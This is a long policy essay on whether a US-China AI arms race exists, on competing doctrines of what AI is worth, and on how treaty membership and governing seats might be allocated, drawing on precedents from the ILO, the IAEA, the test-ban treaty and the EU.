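Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, gave a widely used definition in *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971). An arms race needs two or more parties that see each other as adversaries and are rapidly increasing or improving their weapons. They must also shape their forces by taking into account what the others have done and are likely to do. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), Gray thought it reasonable to apply the term to the United States and the Soviet Union. Each had named the other as its main adversary and followed the other's weapons programmes closely. But he also cited the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's view that the label was as misleading as it was informative.

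In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre used a stricter definition, which Michael Wallace had published in 1979. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities, caused by their rivalry. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions on rivalry and capabilities, but that military AI did not meet the one on spending. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre also objected to the word "arms", because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

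The sums are larger now. The Pentagon's 2027 requests for its autonomous warfare group and its "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" together equal almost 9 percent of American military spending in 2025. The money would also fund much besides AI, and Congress may not approve it.

Wallace's test uses total military spending, and the evidence on that measure is still against an arms race between the two leaders. SIPRI's figure for the United States fell from $997 billion in 2024 to $954 billion in 2025. China raised its official defence budget by a little over 7 percent each year from 2022 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. President Trump has called for about $1.5 trillion for 2027, which would take the United States far past the threshold. But Wallace required at least two states to cross it, and most of the money would have little to do with AI.

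Russia and Ukraine fit better. Between 2016 and 2025, military spending grew by an average of about 36 percent a year in Ukraine and nearly 8 percent in Russia, and Russia's spending grew much faster after the 2022 invasion. However, both states are paying for a war they are already fighting, and the term "arms race" usually refers to preparation for war.

Gray's definition is easier to meet because it counts improvement as well as growth and sets no percentage. The United States and China see each other as adversaries and plan their military AI with each other in mind. The American military has improved its AI. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, reports that AI helped American forces select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. Chinese progress is harder to observe, but an arms race in military AI is now plausible by Gray's definition.

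It could also be ordinary modernisation. In an excerpt in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, Andrew Tan describes the ideas of the political scientist Barry Buzan, who reserves the term "arms racing" for extreme cases. Buzan argues that states keep updating their forces even when they have no particular rival, because they fear that others will gain a technological advantage. When technology changes quickly, these routine updates are hard to tell from a race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* leaves open which of the two is happening with AI.

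### The dispute over China's aims

Neither definition helps much in deciding whether there is a race to superintelligence because, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out, the leading AI companies are not building weapons. Analysts who disagree about whether this race exists mostly disagree about what China wants.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, has argued that talk of such a race went beyond the evidence. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of China to argue against regulation.

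Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such episodes are good reason to distrust the companies' claims about China, although a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Chinese documents are better evidence of China's goals than these claims are.

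China's plans mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. The government's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, counts 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan released in March 2026, about five times as many as in the previous one, and describes a goal of integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. The five-year plan's only commitment on AGI is to "explore development paths". The usual Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

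Guidelines that the Communist Party and the cabinet issued in October 2026 are more ambitious about technology. The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports that they call for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies, and for a state-led "new nationwide system" to speed up landmark products. But the products they name are ones such as connected cars, AI-enabled phones and humanoid robots. Officials could also be held accountable for major losses from blind investment, which suggests that the government is not about to stake everything on superintelligence.

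The opposing view is that the race is real. Perry World House expects competition between the United States and China over AGI to intensify as the technology gets closer. The best evidence for this view comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Two other companies have described the feedback that could lead to superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

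The spending is small relative to the ambitions. Alibaba's $53 billion covers three years and includes computing for its cloud customers, while OpenAI has committed nearly as much to compute for 2026 alone. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

The Party may be changing its mind too. In November 2026 its theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article presented superintelligence more as a danger than as a prize, though it did not call for slowing down.

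The newer evidence therefore weakens Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's case about Chinese companies more than their case about the government. A serious state effort would require the government to gather a large share of the country's chips for a single project. That would be hard to hide completely, and Transformer found no concerted move to do it.

American aims are not entirely clear either. President Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His administration uses that word for all AI, so he was boasting about American technology in general, not announcing a project. In 2024, a congressional commission did recommend a Manhattan Project for AGI. *Against racing to AGI* lists this and many similar calls, but in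 July 2025 it still expressed doubt that a race to AGI had begun.

### Beliefs about AI and the prize

A state that clearly wants to win the AI race may not have decided which kind of victory it wants. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) distinguishes three aims. A government that wants military victory will guard its best models closely, even from friendly countries. One that wants economic victory will sell AI as widely as it can. One that wants a larger sphere of influence will offer AI to countries that promise to side with it. Leicht thought that neither Washington nor Beijing had chosen among these aims.

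What a government tries to win depends largely on what it thinks AI will become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts expert opinion into three groups. Under the dominance doctrine, the first state to build superintelligence will be able to disarm all the others easily and keep them subdued. On this view, the prize is control of the world, and only the United States and China have much chance of winning it.

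Under the extinction doctrine, AI advances about as fast as under the dominance doctrine, but humans will probably lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, so there is nothing to win. The actors that matter are those that might build superintelligence anyway and those that could help prevent it. This list is longer than the dominance doctrine's, because a reckless country in third place would be as dangerous as the leader if it built superintelligence.

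Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without overturning the economy or the military balance. The prize is faster growth and a larger share of world markets, and dozens of countries can compete for it. Many experts don't commit to a single doctrine, and the paper acknowledges that the boundaries between doctrines aren't sharp.

A government can change its doctrine without any change in its capabilities. According to Transformer, key officials in the Biden administration came to fear that AGI would arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and his colleague David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology. Officials with either view would treat the Gulf states as major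 actors, the first group because chips or models might leak to China from data centres there, and the second because those data centres are a market for American technology.

Chinese officials have mostly sounded as if they believe in replacement. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the fullest argument for treating wide economic use as the prize. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which raise productivity in many industries but take decades to spread. He criticises the common view that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries. In his account, the country that spreads general-purpose technologies most widely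 gains the most, even if others invented them. To do this, it needs institutions that train a large supply of ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to local needs, because a few brilliant researchers are not enough.

Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economy because it trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine-based manufacturing more widely. In the late twentieth century Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because the United States was better at putting computers to work across its economy.

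Scharre argues that countries gain an advantage by adopting new technology early. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialised late. He expects the most important benefits of AI to come from civilian uses, because higher productivity compounds over time.

If Ding is right, the list of major actors should include large economies that could use AI well, whoever makes the best models. Japan, Germany, South Korea and India become more important, and India's large software workforce counts for more than its lack of a frontier model. China remains near the top. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went there, according to VandeHei. The United Arab Emirates gains less than its high rate of AI use might suggest, because a small country that adopts AI perfectly may become very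 rich but will still be too small to shift the balance between the great powers.

Leicht and Ball argue similarly in *The Race Worth Winning* (February 2026) that adapting frontier AI is the best chance for middle powers. Späth, an analyst at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, goes further and describes two contests. In the one between the United States and China, the first to get ahead wins. Everyone else needs only AI that is good enough, and can usually get it because open models have caught up with the frontier within months.

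The argument relies on countries keeping access to foreign models. When the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced model in June 2026, a country that had built its public services around the model would have had to switch quickly to a weaker one. Leicht warned in a 2025 essay that if the superpowers restrict access to their models, middle powers will have to choose a patron to remain competitive. The argument also relies on Ding's evidence, which comes from technologies that took decades to spread. If AI soon does most AI research, the leader might gain a decisive advantage before anyone has finished adapting the previous generation of models.

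### Counting capabilities or intentions

A military planner might object that none of this should affect the list, because intentions are hidden and a government can adopt a new goal at a single meeting, while a chip factory takes years to build. Gray made the related point in 1971 that a state in an arms race probably can't ignore an opponent's build-up just because it thinks the opponent is doing it for domestic reasons. On this view, China's capacity to train near-frontier models matters more than its five-year plans, because the chips and engineers that serve car factories today could work on superintelligence next year.

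This is sound advice for deciding whom to watch, but judgements of capability are less objective than they look. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that American estimates of Chinese strength often mistake ambitions for achievements. A planner who claims to count only capabilities may therefore also be counting announced goals.

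Treating a state as a racer also risks making it one. Scharre describes the general problem as a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond. Fears about French work on poison gas encouraged Germany's own work before it used gas in the First World War. Both sides ended up with gas, which caused more suffering and gave neither much advantage.

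Something similar could happen with AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that the possibility of an intelligence explosion could set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race. The American AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens with a line about a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a participant at a conference in Shanghai said at the time that the plan made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety measures. This is one person's account, not evidence that Beijing has changed its policy in response, but it suggests how such a change could happen.

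Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice facing two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control of superintelligence, both suffer a cost C. The model puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. In a simplified version, a state whose rival has paused gains by racing if

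0.85 × [1 − W(1 − q)] − 0.15C > 1 − W(1 − p)

where p is its chance of winning if it pauses too, and q is its chance if it races. Suppose that racing raises its chance from 50 to 90 percent. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), racing pays as long as C is below about 1.8, meaning that catastrophe is less than 1.8 times as bad as winning is good. If the winner's advantage is only half as large, the limit falls to about 0.4. The probabilities are invented, but they show how two governments with the same chips could make opposite choices because one believes in the dominance doctrine and the other doesn't.

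In the region of the full model that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. A mistaken belief that China is racing could then start a race that neither side wants. In the Subversion region, the leader prefers to pause and the follower races to overtake it, so the leader could lose its lead by believing the follower's peaceful statements. Which region the United States and China are in depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is, and *Qiushi*'s warning is some evidence that the Chinese government sees it as increasingly dangerous.

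## Legal status: statehood, recognition and treaty membership

A government willing to pause its AI programme if its rival does the same needs a way to bind the rival, usually a treaty. Legal status determines who can take part in one. A state can sign a treaty, take on duties under it, vote in the bodies it sets up, and answer for breaches. OpenAI cannot do any of this, although it has more AI compute than most countries. A treaty limiting training runs would bind the United States, which would then have to pass laws that bind OpenAI.

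A state that signs a treaty normally takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University, which keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements, counts 143 signatories to the Arms Trade Treaty, of which 25 have yet to ratify. It concludes that domestic politics is the main constraint on good agreements, because someone at home has to be willing to accept the burden of keeping them.

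### Statehood and recognition

The best-known definition of a state comes from the *Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), usually called the Montevideo Convention after the city in Uruguay where nineteen countries in the Americas signed it. Under Article 1, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the "capacity to enter into relations with the other states". The Convention sets no minimum size, so Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, qualifies. Nauru has the same vote as India in the UN General Assembly. Under Article 4, states are legally equal and their rights do not depend on their power.

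Under Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention, a state exists whether or not other states recognise it. Lawyers call this the declarative theory. Under the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state only through recognition. Recognition matters in practice under both theories, because a government needs partners to make treaties, and existing members usually decide who may join an international organisation. More than half of the UN's members recognise Kosovo, but it cannot join the UN while Russia is ready to veto its application.

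Under Article 7, a government can also recognise a new state tacitly, through any act that implies an intention to do so. Governments that want to deal with a disputed state without recognising it therefore choose the form of their agreements carefully.

### Taiwan

Taiwan appears to meet the Montevideo tests. It has about 23 million people, a territory it has governed separately from mainland China since 1949, an elected government, and unofficial relations with most of the world. But only about a dozen states recognise it, under its official name, the Republic of China. The jurist James Crawford argued that Taiwan was not a state because it had never clearly claimed to be separate from China.

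Taiwan's legal position used to be much stronger. Its government held China's seat at the UN until 1971, when the General Assembly gave the seat to the People's Republic. It also belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of the agency's Board of Governors, lists "China", then represented by the government in Taipei, among the members elected in 1963.

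Any treaty on AI chips has to deal with Taiwan because Taiwanese factories make nearly all the leading ones. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and accept inspections of its chip factories.

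Taiwan's nuclear arrangement is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it kept a former member inside a system it had already joined, which is easier than bringing in a new one. The government in Taipei signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, before most countries switched recognition to Beijing, although Scher and colleagues describe Taiwan as never having signed it. The arrangement also depended on American pressure. Taiwan worked secretly on nuclear weapons while under inspection, and the United States made it stop in 1988 after a senior scientist defected.

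Another difficulty is that the draft would allow only parties to the treaty to own or operate chip factories that could contribute to superintelligence. Taken literally, this would require Taiwan to give up its leading factories if it stayed outside the treaty, so the drafters would need to add an exception. Each party must also police everyone within its jurisdiction, and Beijing claims that Taiwan is within China's. On that reading, China's signature would cover Taiwan's factories, but Beijing does not control them, and Taipei would be unlikely to admit inspectors on those terms.

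Treaty drafters can avoid the question of statehood by opening membership to non-states. The World Trade Organization admits any customs territory that runs its own trade policy, and Taiwan joined in 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". An AI treaty could similarly admit any territory that controls its own chip production. China accepted the trade formula but has since become less accommodating. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 and has not been invited since. An AI treaty may therefore be unable to give Taiwan a vote, even if it needs Taiwan's cooperation.

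### "Chief industrial importance"

States are legally equal, so drafters who want to give some of them more weight have to write a rule for it. An early example comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), which governments founded in 1919 to set standards for working conditions. The Treaty of Versailles, as printed in the US State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*, gave eight of the twelve government seats on the ILO's Governing Body to the members "of the chief industrial importance". The Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, settled disputes about which members these were.

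The ILO used statistics to choose members of its Governing Body, hoping to keep politics out of the decision. Gidney finds in *The Development Dichotomy* that it used relative economic indicators, which produced a heavily European Governing Body. These indicators compare a country's industry with its population or area, so they favoured small industrial countries such as Switzerland over India, whose industry was large in total but small per person. The same choice between totals and rates now moves Luxembourg up and down AI rankings.

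India protested and, according to the New Zealand Herald's *The League of Nations* (1922), took Switzerland's seat, beating Poland, which had French support. India was still under British rule and did not control its own foreign policy, so it would have struggled to pass the Montevideo test. The newspaper noted that the British Empire now had three of the eight seats. India could challenge the statistics because it was a legal member, but its membership also gave London more influence than a single state would normally have.

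The ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* now reserves ten of 28 government seats for members of chief industrial importance. India has held one since 1922, according to its Ministry of Labour. The vague wording has remained fairly useful, because the ILO could add China and Brazil to the group without rewriting the criterion. Abolishing the privilege is much harder. In 1986, ILO members adopted an amendment that would abolish it, but the amendment cannot take effect unless at least five of the ten privileged states ratify it, and for decades most of them did not.

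### The "most advanced" in atomic energy

The IAEA's rule is closer to what an AI treaty might use, because it ranks states by their command of a technology. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the outgoing Board of Governors designates ten states as the "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", based partly on their output of source materials, chiefly uranium. If a region has none of the ten, its most advanced member also gets a seat. The agency's full membership elects 22 more. The Board now has 35 members with one vote each, and decides most questions by simple majority. An advanced state can therefore expect to keep its seat, but it has no veto.

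Other states objected to this approach during the 1956 negotiations. According to Mayhew, Egypt wanted countries that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. India then received a designated seat as the most advanced member in South Asia.

The rule worked well when a new power, the People's Republic of China, joined in 1984. The Board agreed unanimously and without discussion to recommend an extra designated seat, and China took its place at once, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990.

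Naming states worked less well. The original Statute reserved two seats for Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, which took turns as producers of uranium and other source materials. Belgium had argued that without the producers "there would be no Agency". Most of Belgium's uranium came from the Congo, which became independent in 1960, but Belgium was still on the list in 1963. Drafters who reserved a seat for Taiwan or the Netherlands because of a chokepoint would face the same risk, since factories can move or lose their monopoly.

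Efforts at the IAEA to replace the wording with numbers have failed. In 1988 a working group tried dividing the seats by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of source materials, and financial contribution, but concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. Experts tried again in the 1990s and largely agreed on the criteria but not on their weights. Composite AI rankings have the same problem with weights, but their compilers can choose the weights themselves, while the IAEA's members had to agree on them.

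The Board has also not kept pace with the agency's growth. In 1957, 23 of the agency's 60 members sat on the Board, or 38 percent. Now 35 of about 180 do, or 19 percent. A 1999 amendment would expand the Board to 43 seats, but by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 states had accepted it. Even Kazakhstan, which mines more uranium than any other country, could not stand for an elected seat for more than thirty years because no regional group would admit it. The Far East group admitted it only after it threatened to run against the Philippines in 2025.

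### A list of 44 states and a cut-off date

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only after ratification "by all States listed in Annex 2". The annex names 44 countries that had taken part in the final negotiations and, according to IAEA records, had nuclear power or research reactors. The list was easy to apply, and it reassured governments that the ban would not bind them while a nuclear-capable rival remained outside it.

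It also gave each of the 44 a veto over the treaty's entry into force. India refused to sign because it objected to a rule that made the treaty depend on India's signature. Pakistan and North Korea have not signed either. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the treaty has never entered into force. It may still have discouraged testing. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only state known to have exploded a nuclear device. The list is out of date, though. It includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of an old research reactor and omits the United Arab Emirates, which has generated nuclear power since 2020.

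The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and any other country that joined had to do so as a state without nuclear weapons. The cut-off meant that no government could gain this status by testing a bomb later, but it also fixed the group permanently. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. It has stayed outside, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their usual restrictions on nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty.

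An AI treaty could set a similar date, recognising as AI powers only those states that hosted a frontier developer on 30 July 2026, the date Schwab and colleagues used in their test. This would remove any reason to train a huge model just to gain a seat. But if a French company crossed the threshold a year later, France would have the same complaint as India.

### A council of two

The best-developed proposal for an AI treaty is the draft that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, and published in November 2025. Any country may join the treaty, but only members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, may vote. The Council sets policy and the budget, approves short-notice inspections, and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the system. It acts by consensus, and each Council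 member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

Other states would have little say. The Council may invite them to take part in its debates without a vote, and it may later add members, but no state has a right to a seat. MIRI's *Summary* says the Council will consist of the two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately". Amendments need the Council's consensus, and a member must give twelve months' notice before leaving.

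The United States and China would have power over even quite small projects, because inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing any training run above 10²² FLOP, apart from exempted uses such as medicine. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would reach that threshold in about 18 days, so a French university could need China's approval to train a modest model.

Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can respond faster, and that no agreement would work without these two countries. That is probably right about frontier models, but a council of two can easily deadlock, because the consensus rule would let either country block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep monitoring each other with satellites and other intelligence.

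Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board, though the Board is much larger and decides by majority. Another proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closer to the Board. It proposes a council of fifteen, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected from the treaty's other parties. Each member has one vote, and a majority can order an inspection, so the elected members could send inspectors to an American data centre even if all five permanent members objected.

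Smaller countries would have good reason to prefer this version, and the superpowers to refuse it. It guarantees seats to Russia, Britain and France because of a 1945 settlement, while India and Japan would have to win elections. The MIRI draft follows the current distribution of AI power more closely but gives other countries less reason to join.

### The 20 percent threshold

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori and colleagues propose a middle-power agreement that would take effect once its signatories have at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The agreement doesn't name any countries. Signatories would not have to confront anyone until it takes effect.

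World GDP was about $117 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, and world population was about 8.2 billion. A coalition therefore needs about $23 trillion and 1.65 billion people. The shares below use rounded estimates from the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations for that year.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | no |
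| The same countries and India | 34% | 27% | yes |
| EU members and India only | 22% | 23% | yes |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh | 8% | 32% | no |

The rich coalition easily passes the GDP test but has less than half the people it needs. Adding India, which has almost 18 percent of the world's population, would be enough to close the gap. Without India, the coalition would need all four of the next most populous countries outside the two superpowers (Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil). Adding all four would bring it to about 21 percent of world population, while adding any three would leave it short.

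The six populous countries in the last row fall short on output instead. They have nearly a third of the world's people but only 8 percent of its output. Adjusting for price differences would raise that to about 16 percent, which is still too low. Rich and poor countries must therefore work together to meet the threshold, which should make it harder to dismiss the agreement as a club of either. Neither superpower could bring it into force alone, because the United States has too few people and China is slightly below 20 percent on both measures.

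India would have a strong bargaining position, and its record suggests it would use that position. It remained in the ILO and the IAEA, which gave it privileged seats, but refused to join the two nuclear treaties, which offered it no such privilege. It would probably ask drafters for a permanent place on any governing council.

The wording also leaves unclear whether a state counts toward the total when it signs or when it ratifies. If signatures are enough, the agreement could take effect before the parliaments of its largest members have approved the sanctions it requires. If ratification is necessary, a single parliament could delay the agreement for years. For example, the American government signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

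GDP and population are also indirect measures of power over AI. The EU and India could bring the agreement into force by themselves, with ASML's lithography machines but without Nvidia or TSMC. Taiwan would add less than 1 percent to either total. A third condition, such as a minimum share of the world's capacity to make advanced chips, would measure the coalition's leverage more directly. But the agreement might then depend on Taiwan, which many of the other signatories do not recognise as a state.

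## The European Union as a single actor

Almost every government deals with the European Union, though it isn't a state and doesn't claim to be one. Lawyers call it a supranational body, which means its member states have transferred to it some of their power to make binding decisions. Whether it counts as one actor in an AI race depends on which powers they have transferred.

### What the treaties allow

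The EU's powers come from two main treaties, the Treaty on European Union and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The first gives the Union legal personality, so it can own property, go to court and sign agreements in its own name. The Union has only the powers its members confer on it, and they keep the rest.

Under the second treaty, a few of those powers belong to the Union alone, including customs, trade policy and the competition rules of the single market. If an AI treaty required its parties to put tariffs on a country that kept working towards superintelligence, France could not comply by itself, because it has no separate tariffs to raise. Drafters who want Europe to take part in trade penalties therefore need the EU's agreement as well as its members'.

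The Union shares the power to regulate the single market with its members, who may legislate only where it has not. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act under this power, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopted it. The Council needed only a qualified majority, normally 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population, so no single government could have vetoed the Act.

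The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. The European Commission enforces the rules for these models itself. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model from the market. For a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million.

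The EU can also conclude international agreements within its powers. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) sets out the procedure in Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council authorises negotiations, the Commission conducts them, and the Council concludes the agreement. Parliament must first consent if the agreement covers a subject on which it legislates within the EU. The EU used this procedure for the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries, and signed the convention in September 2024. Article 218 does not cover non-binding declarations, an omission that became important in 2026.

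### What the treaties withhold

Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Most decisions on foreign and defence policy require unanimity. A government can abstain without blocking a decision, but a single vote against stops it. Economic sanctions start with a unanimous decision of this kind. Unanimity has slowed the EU but not paralysed it, and in the second half of 2026 the Commission was preparing its 22nd package of sanctions against Russia.

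The EU has no army. Its treaties oblige members to help one another against an armed attack, but each member decides what help to give. The EU's main military instrument is funding. Clapp describes the SAFE scheme, which offers up to €150 billion in loans, backed by the EU budget, for joint arms purchases that may include AI. National governments choose the weapons and control them after purchase.

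The AI Act excludes military systems because of this division. A company that sells an image-recognition system to hospitals must comply with the Act, but a version it builds only to pick out tanks is exempt. Clapp mentions that some experts still expect the Act to influence later debates about military AI, though it would do so by example.

The EU and its member states share responsibility for export controls. The EU keeps a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities grant or refuse the licences, and a member state can add its own items for public security reasons. The Dutch government did so in 2023, when it imposed extra controls on ASML's chipmaking machines. Europe's strongest chokepoint in the AI supply chain is therefore mainly under Dutch control, and an analyst who counts it as an EU strength assumes that the Dutch government would use it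 as the other members wished.

### Four tests of actorness

Political scientists use the word "actorness" for how far a body such as the EU can behave as a single actor in world politics. Joseph Jupille and James Caporaso proposed the four best-known tests in 1998, in a study of the EU's part in environmental diplomacy. Recognition means that outsiders accept the body and deal with it. Authority is its legal power to act on the subject. Autonomy means that its institutions are distinct from its members' governments and can affect the outcome. Cohesion is the ability to form a consistent position and keep to it. A body can pass a test only partly, and can do well on trade but badly on defence.

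The EU has a good deal of recognition as an actor on AI. In July 2026, all UN members met in Geneva for the first meeting of its kind dedicated to AI governance. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke there for the EU and its member states, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The EU also endorsed the leaders' declaration of India's AI summit in its own name, as the Commission announced in *European Union endorses Leaders Declaration AI Summit India*. But the EU has no vote in the UN General Assembly, where each of its 27 member states has one. It also could not join the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which as written is open only to countries.

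The EU's authority over AI depends on what the AI is for. Spain hosted a summit on military AI in 2026, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the 45 states that had endorsed the outcome. The list includes 22 EU members but not the EU itself. The five members missing from it are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All except Slovakia border Russia or Belarus, which might make them wary of limits on their weapons, although they may just not have endorsed the outcome yet.

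The best example of the EU's autonomy is a dispute with Apple. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Apple left the EU out of the launch of its upgraded Siri AI. Apple blamed privacy and security problems arising from the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to work with rivals' products. The Commission said it had refused Apple's request for an 18-month exemption. No member government could veto that refusal, not even that of Ireland, where Apple has its European headquarters.

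Autonomy here means the EU's independence from its member states. When European politicians speak of "strategic autonomy", they usually mean independence from outside powers, and the EU has much less of that. Apple's decision also shows that although the Commission can set conditions for selling a product in Europe, it cannot make a company sell there.

The EU's cohesion is the hardest to judge, because members can disagree for months and still reach a common position. Two disputes over American chip policy put outside pressure on that cohesion.

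### The American chip tiers of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule was meant to keep advanced chips from China, including chips that might reach Chinese users through other countries. Eighteen allies could buy chips without limits, most other countries would face quotas, and China and other states already under an arms embargo remained under much stricter controls.

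The rule split the EU. TRT World (2025) names the members among the exempt allies, and the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names the members that faced limits:

| Treatment | EU members |
|---|---|
| No limits (10) | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |
| Quotas (17) | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal, Luxembourg |

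Military alliances do not explain the division. Ireland was in the exempt group even though it is neutral, and Poland was not, even though it spent a larger share of its GDP on defence in 2024 than any other NATO member.

The basic quota was about 50,000 H100s per country for the three years to 2027. Companies with special approval could exceed it. Small orders, such as those from universities and medical institutions, were exempt, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*. The quota would have made little difference to Malta, but it could have seriously hindered a country that wanted a data centre for frontier training, which may need 100,000 chips or more.

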